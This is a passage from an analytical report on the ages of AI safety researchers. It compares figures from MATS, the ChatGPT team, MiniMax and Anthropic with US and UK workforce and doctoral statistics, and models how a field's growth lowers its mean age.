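The few biographies that give dates are probably not typical. The three completed degrees in them date from 2014, 2017 and 2020. Six other people mention at least 15 years of work, some of them 20 or more, but give no graduation year. Averaging only the biographies with dates would probably make the staff seem younger than they are.

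At least four of the research managers had spent ten years or more in an earlier career, in fields such as insurance, diplomacy and software. If they started work at 22, they are at least 32. They could be much older, because short biographies often leave out earlier jobs, years of study and time away from work.

Few of the people on MATS's staff page have research as their main job, so even exact ages for them would not show how old MATS's researchers are. Nearly 30 are research managers, who support fellows and their mentors, and most of the others work in operations, recruitment, finance or community support. The page does not list the fellows, whose median age is 27 according to MATS's co-executive director. Many of the staff had long careers before joining MATS, so their ages could easily make its researchers seem older than they are.

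For organisations that do employ researchers, someone compiling ages would have to go from the staff page to individual CVs, LinkedIn profiles and university records. Gates's sample suggests that this can work well for people who write conference papers, but it would probably leave more gaps among governance researchers and staff with a small public profile.

### Ages published for AI companies

No AI company seems to have published the ages of its safety team. The closest figures for a team at a leading Western company are in the *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023), which AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers, produced with the AI developer Zhipu. They looked up the 87 people OpenAI had credited on its website as contributors to ChatGPT.

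AMiner had ages for 82 of them. Twenty-eight were in their twenties, 50 in their thirties, three in their forties and one was 60 or older. The mean was 32. The median must have been in the thirties, since only about a third of them were under 30.

This was a product team, not a safety team or the whole of OpenAI. One person had the job title "Alignment" and another was an AI policy researcher. But titles are a poor guide to who worked on safety, because 37 of the 87 people had the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show how senior someone was or what they worked on. At least some of the team were interested in safety, since one of the four who had already left OpenAI had gone to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

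It is unclear how AMiner found the ages. According to its legal notice, the report's material comes from automated analysis and isn't guaranteed to be accurate. The report lacks degree information for five members of the team and ages for the same number, so AMiner may have worked out the ages from education records. If so, the mean of 32 is probably a little too low. The education figures also contain an error, since the numbers with a bachelor's, a master's and a PhD add up to 80, not 82. The percentages would fit 30 people with PhDs rather than the 28 listed.

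*Analyzing the research power behind ChatGPT* (Huang, 2023) gives the same ages, but it is a press account of AMiner's report, not a separate count. Jeffrey Ding's English translation describes the team as "very old" in one sentence, evidently a mistake for "very young".

MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer founded in early 2022, had 385 employees in September 2025, with an average age of 29, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), which covered the company's listing prospectus. Nearly 74% of them worked in research and development. The average includes all staff, from engineers to office workers, so it is weak evidence about the age of any safety team.

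The average at MiniMax was three years lower than that of the ChatGPT team, but this doesn't show that staff at AI companies are getting younger, because the two figures come from different countries, years and parts of a company. Staff at technology companies in general seem to have been getting older. Fortune (2026) reports data from Pave, which makes software for managing pay, on the share of workers aged 21 to 25. Between January 2023 and August 2025, that share fell from 15% to 6.8% at large public technology companies and from 9.3% to 6.8% at large private ones.

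Pave's data don't show whether AI companies followed the same trend. If they did, the ages of OpenAI's staff in early 2023 would be a poor guide to the ages of its staff today, though safety teams may have hired differently from the rest of their companies.

No government institute seems to have published the ages of its researchers. Official workforce statistics usually cover whole departments, so they are too broad to help. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and an average age for the department would include thousands of other civil servants.

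### Who is missing from public listings

A company's leaders are the easiest people there to find. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, updated in May 2026, names 64 "people with power" at a company of around 3,000 employees. The 64 include managers, board directors and members of an independent oversight body. Even if all of them were employees, the chart would cover only about 2% of the staff.

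Suppose, for illustration, that those 64 people had a mean age of 42 and the other 2,936 had a mean age of 33. The mean for the whole company would be 33.2, so an estimate based on the chart would be almost nine years too high. Leaders of young companies are not always much older than their staff. For example, MiniMax's draft listing document gives the ages of three of its executive directors as 29, 31 and 32.

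A staff page that listed everyone when it was written can still miss people hired since. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023, according to Palazzolo, so it grew about tenfold in 29 months. At that rate, a complete staff list would be missing about 38% of employees after six months, even if nobody left. Many of the missing people might be junior, which would make the staff seem older than they are, but a company growing that fast also hires experienced people.

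Contractors may not appear on a staff page because another firm employs them or because they will be there for only a few months. Some employers also leave out security staff, whose names could help an attacker choose targets. It isn't obvious whether these omissions raise or lower the average age, because a contractor could be a recent graduate or a consultant with 30 years of experience.

Organisations also differ in which staff they list. MATS's page goes well beyond the leadership, including a security lead and a junior operations associate who is still an undergraduate. A company that names only its heads of research would look older than MATS even if the two had identical staff.

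## Whether the measured ages are low for a research field

The measured ages in AI safety look low beside official figures for most professions, but much of the gap disappears when the comparison is between people at the same career stage. The median MATS fellow is 27 and the median respondent to the EA Survey is 31. The median employed person in the United States was 42.1 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*.

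| US group | Median age | Intake or stock |
|---|---|---|
| New doctorates in computer science, 2024 | 30.4 | Intake |
| Software developers, 2025 | 38.6 | Stock |
| Life, physical and social science workers, 2025 | 39.7 | Stock |
| Computer and mathematical workers, 2025 | 40.7 | Stock |
| All employed people, 2025 | 42.1 | Stock |
| University and college teachers, 2025 | 49.2 | Stock |

The workforce figures for 2025 average only eleven months, because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October. The missing month seems to have made little difference, since four of the five medians are within 0.2 years of those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* for all of 2024. The median for science workers was 1.1 years higher in 2024, so small differences involving that group mean little.

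The doctorate figure is from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. It is based on the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a census of people who complete research doctorates in the United States. The 2024 survey's target population was 58,131 people at 459 institutions, according to the center.

### Comparing an intake with a stock

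The median MATS fellow, at 27, is almost 14 years younger than the median computer and mathematical worker, at 40.7. This gap doesn't show how much younger AI safety is than computing, because the fellows are new entrants, while the workers include people who started in the 1980s.

The same mistake, judging a field's age by its newcomers, would make almost any profession look young. New doctorate holders in computer science are nearly 19 years younger than university teachers, but that doesn't show that university staff are young. If everyone in a profession joined at 27 and left at 65, and its size never changed, the median newcomer would be 27 and the median member 46.

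### Fellows and doctoral students

Doctoral students are a better match for fellows, since both are learning to do research under supervision. The median computer science doctorate took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, and the median age at completion was 30.4. Subtracting one median from the other is only approximate, but it gives a typical starting age of about 25. A student halfway through would be 27 or 28, about the same age as the median MATS fellow.

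MATS also admits people without a bachelor's degree, whom a doctoral programme would normally turn away, and they make up about 20% of fellows. If they are the youngest 20%, the median age of the other fellows is the 60th percentile for all fellows. That is about 28 or 29 if ages follow the log-normal curve that starts at 17, which fits what MATS's co-executive director has said about fellows' ages. Fellows with a degree may therefore be slightly older than doctoral students in computer science.

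New PhD recipients are a worse match for MATS fellows. They are about three years older than the median fellow, but they have finished their training, while only about 15% of fellows have a PhD. A fair comparison would include only those fellows, but MATS has not published their ages.

The shares of doctoral students and MATS fellows who are over 40 also look similar. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients* shows that 7.6% of new doctorates in computer and information sciences were over 40 in 2024, and 3.5% were over 45. Most of those over 45 would have been about 40 or older when they started. So the share of doctoral students over 40 is probably about 3% at the start and nearly 8% at the end. The share of MATS fellows over 40 could be from 2% to 7%, depending on whether the oldest person Kidd mentioned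 was a fellow or only an applicant.

The median age at doctorate for all computer and information sciences has been fairly stable, at 31.0 in the 2022 edition and 30.8 in both the 2023 edition and 2024. It varies more by subject. The median was 29.3 in mathematics and statistics but 33.2 in the social sciences, so a fellowship that took mostly governance researchers should have older fellows than one that took mostly mathematicians, even if both recruited at the same career stage.

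Growth makes a whole field look young by raising the share of newcomers, but it can't do this to an intake of fellows, because all of them are newcomers. The comparison with doctoral students also suggests that fellows aren't younger, so there is no age gap to attribute to growth.

### The effective altruism community and software workers

The median respondent to the EA Survey is 7.6 years younger than the median software developer and almost ten years younger than the median computer and mathematical worker. But the workforce figures cover only people with jobs, and 23.3% of the survey's respondents were students.

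Removing the students narrows the gap. If they are the youngest 23.3% of respondents, the median age of the others is at about the 62nd percentile of the whole sample. The published results don't give that percentile, but the 2024 LessWrong survey had the same median age and an upper quartile of 37. If ages in the EA Survey have a similar spread, the median for non-students is about 34, or a little lower because some students are probably older than some workers. A gap of about five years with software developers would remain.

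Shorter involvement could account for the rest of the age difference. The age bands for software developers imply a mean age of about 40. If they typically started work at 23 or 24, they have been developers for about 16 years. Respondents to the EA Survey had been involved for about 5.7 years. If they had still joined at a mean age of 26.7 but stayed for 16 years, their mean age would be about 43, higher than the developers'.

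This doesn't show how much is due to growth alone, since people drifting away from the community also shortens the average length of membership. A new community also doesn't have to be made up of young people. Someone can discover effective altruism at 65, though few people become software developers at that age. Most of the respondents also aren't safety researchers.

### Other AI researchers

Comparing AI safety researchers with AI researchers in general would avoid many of these problems, because the two groups do similar work and often publish at the same conferences. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a category for computer and information research scientists, but it didn't publish a median age for 2025 because the category had only 29,000 people. The age bands suggest a median of about 37 in 2025 and 35 in 2024, if ages are spread evenly within each band. These estimates are rough,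 and they leave out doctoral students who have no job in the occupation.

The AI researchers whom Gates interviewed had an estimated median age of 30, and those in the study of machine consciousness about 32 or 33. Gates's estimates are based on the assumption that researchers finished their first degree at 22, which seems reasonable for computer scientists. The median age at doctorate in the subject is 30.4, and the median time since the bachelor's degree is 8.0 years, which would put the first degree at about 22.4.

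The median age of AE Studio's alignment researchers is 29 or lower. They may be only a year younger than Gates's interviewees, a difference well within random error, or several years younger than both comparison groups. Even a clear gap could be due to AE Studio's recruitment through LessWrong. Conference authors seem to be young whether or not they work on safety.

A large survey of machine learning researchers could have given a better baseline, but the paper does not list age among the details it gives about respondents. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. The team also looked up details such as where respondents took their first degrees, what kind of workplace they had and how often they had been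 cited.

In the same survey, 15% of respondents called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, which the questionnaire described as having worked on the topic. If the team estimated all respondents' ages from their CVs, it could compare this group with the other 85%. Both groups came from the same conferences and answered the same invitation, so many sampling errors would affect them equally. However, the survey's broad definition of safety included making AI systems more robust, so not everyone in the first group would be an AI safety researcher in the narrower sense.

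### The whole field and academic staff

McAleese's headcounts, combined with plausible entry ages, give a mean age of roughly 31 to 37 for AI safety researchers. The age bands for US university and college teachers in all subjects imply a mean of 49 or 50, which is 12 to 18 years higher. Of these teachers, 36% are 55 or older.

British figures give a smaller gap. HESA's *Higher Education Staff Data 2020/21* reports that 31% of academic staff in the United Kingdom were 51 or older and 13% were 30 or younger. If the rest were evenly spread between those ages, the median would be about 44 and the mean similar. The British figures may be lower partly because they include academics not contracted to teach, some of whom are probably early-career researchers. In Wales, the largest age group in 2024/25 was 36 to 45, with 28.3% of staff, according to Medr's *Staff at higher education institutions*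 (2026), but this includes administrators and other staff as well as academics.

Neither country's figures closely match the mix of career stages in AI safety. McAleese's first count included graduate students and MATS participants, whereas academic staff have mostly finished their training. If a university had one doctoral student for every two academics, and the mean ages of the two groups were 28 and 44, the mean age of all its researchers would be (2 × 44 + 28) ÷ 3 ≈ 39. With that hypothetical ratio, the gap with AI safety shrinks to between 2 and 8 years.

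Growth alone could account for a gap of that size. To estimate its effect, one can compare a field that doubles every three years with one that stays the same size, keeping everything else equal. Suppose everyone joins at 28 and retires at 65, a career of *T* = 37 years, and a fraction *d* of members leaves each year before retirement. In a field growing at rate *r*, mean tenure is

1 ÷ *k* − *T* ÷ (e^(*kT*) − 1), where *k* = *r* + *d*.

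The second term corrects for retirement. It hardly matters in a fast-growing field, where few people have been around long enough to retire, but it matters a lot in a stable one. If nobody leaves a stable field early, *k* is zero and mean tenure is half a career, or 18.5 years.

| Share leaving each year before retirement | Mean tenure, stable field | Mean tenure, field doubling every three years | Effect of growth on mean age |
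|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 years | 4.3 years | 14.2 years lower |
| 5% | 13.1 years | 3.6 years | 9.5 years lower |
| 10% | 9.1 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years lower |

In this model, fast growth lowers the field's mean age by 6 to 14 years. A stable field with the same entry age would have a mean age of 37 to 46.5, depending on how many people left early. The upper end is a little above the estimate for British academics. The American gap is larger, and growth would explain all of it only if few people left the field and the entry age was near the upper end of the plausible range.

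This comparison can't confirm that AI safety researchers are young, because the estimate of 31 to 37 is itself derived from the field's growth rate. If their actual mean age were 42, perhaps because many had moved from long careers elsewhere, the headcounts would be the same. The calculation shows only that a field growing this fast can have much younger researchers than a university does, even without recruiting unusually young people.

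### Comparisons with no safety figure

There is no published figure for the share of AI safety researchers over 50. In the United States, 12% of software developers and 17% of computer and mathematical workers are 55 or older. The share may be much lower in AI research, since only 17 of the 541 AI researchers (3%) in the machine consciousness study were 56 or older. For AI safety, the only evidence is a few individual cases, such as the 53-year-old in ARENA's September 2025 cohort.

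AE Studio's anonymised answers might provide a first estimate, but a sample of about 125 is too small to measure a rare group well. If 3% of the field were over 55, a random sample of that size would typically include about four of them, but could easily include anywhere from one to eight.

Many people in AI governance trained in law, but their ages can't be compared with the US lawyers' median of 46.4 because no source separates them from technical researchers. There are also no separate age figures for senior safety researchers, who could be compared with professors, or for safety teams at AI companies, which could be compared with other research teams at the same companies.
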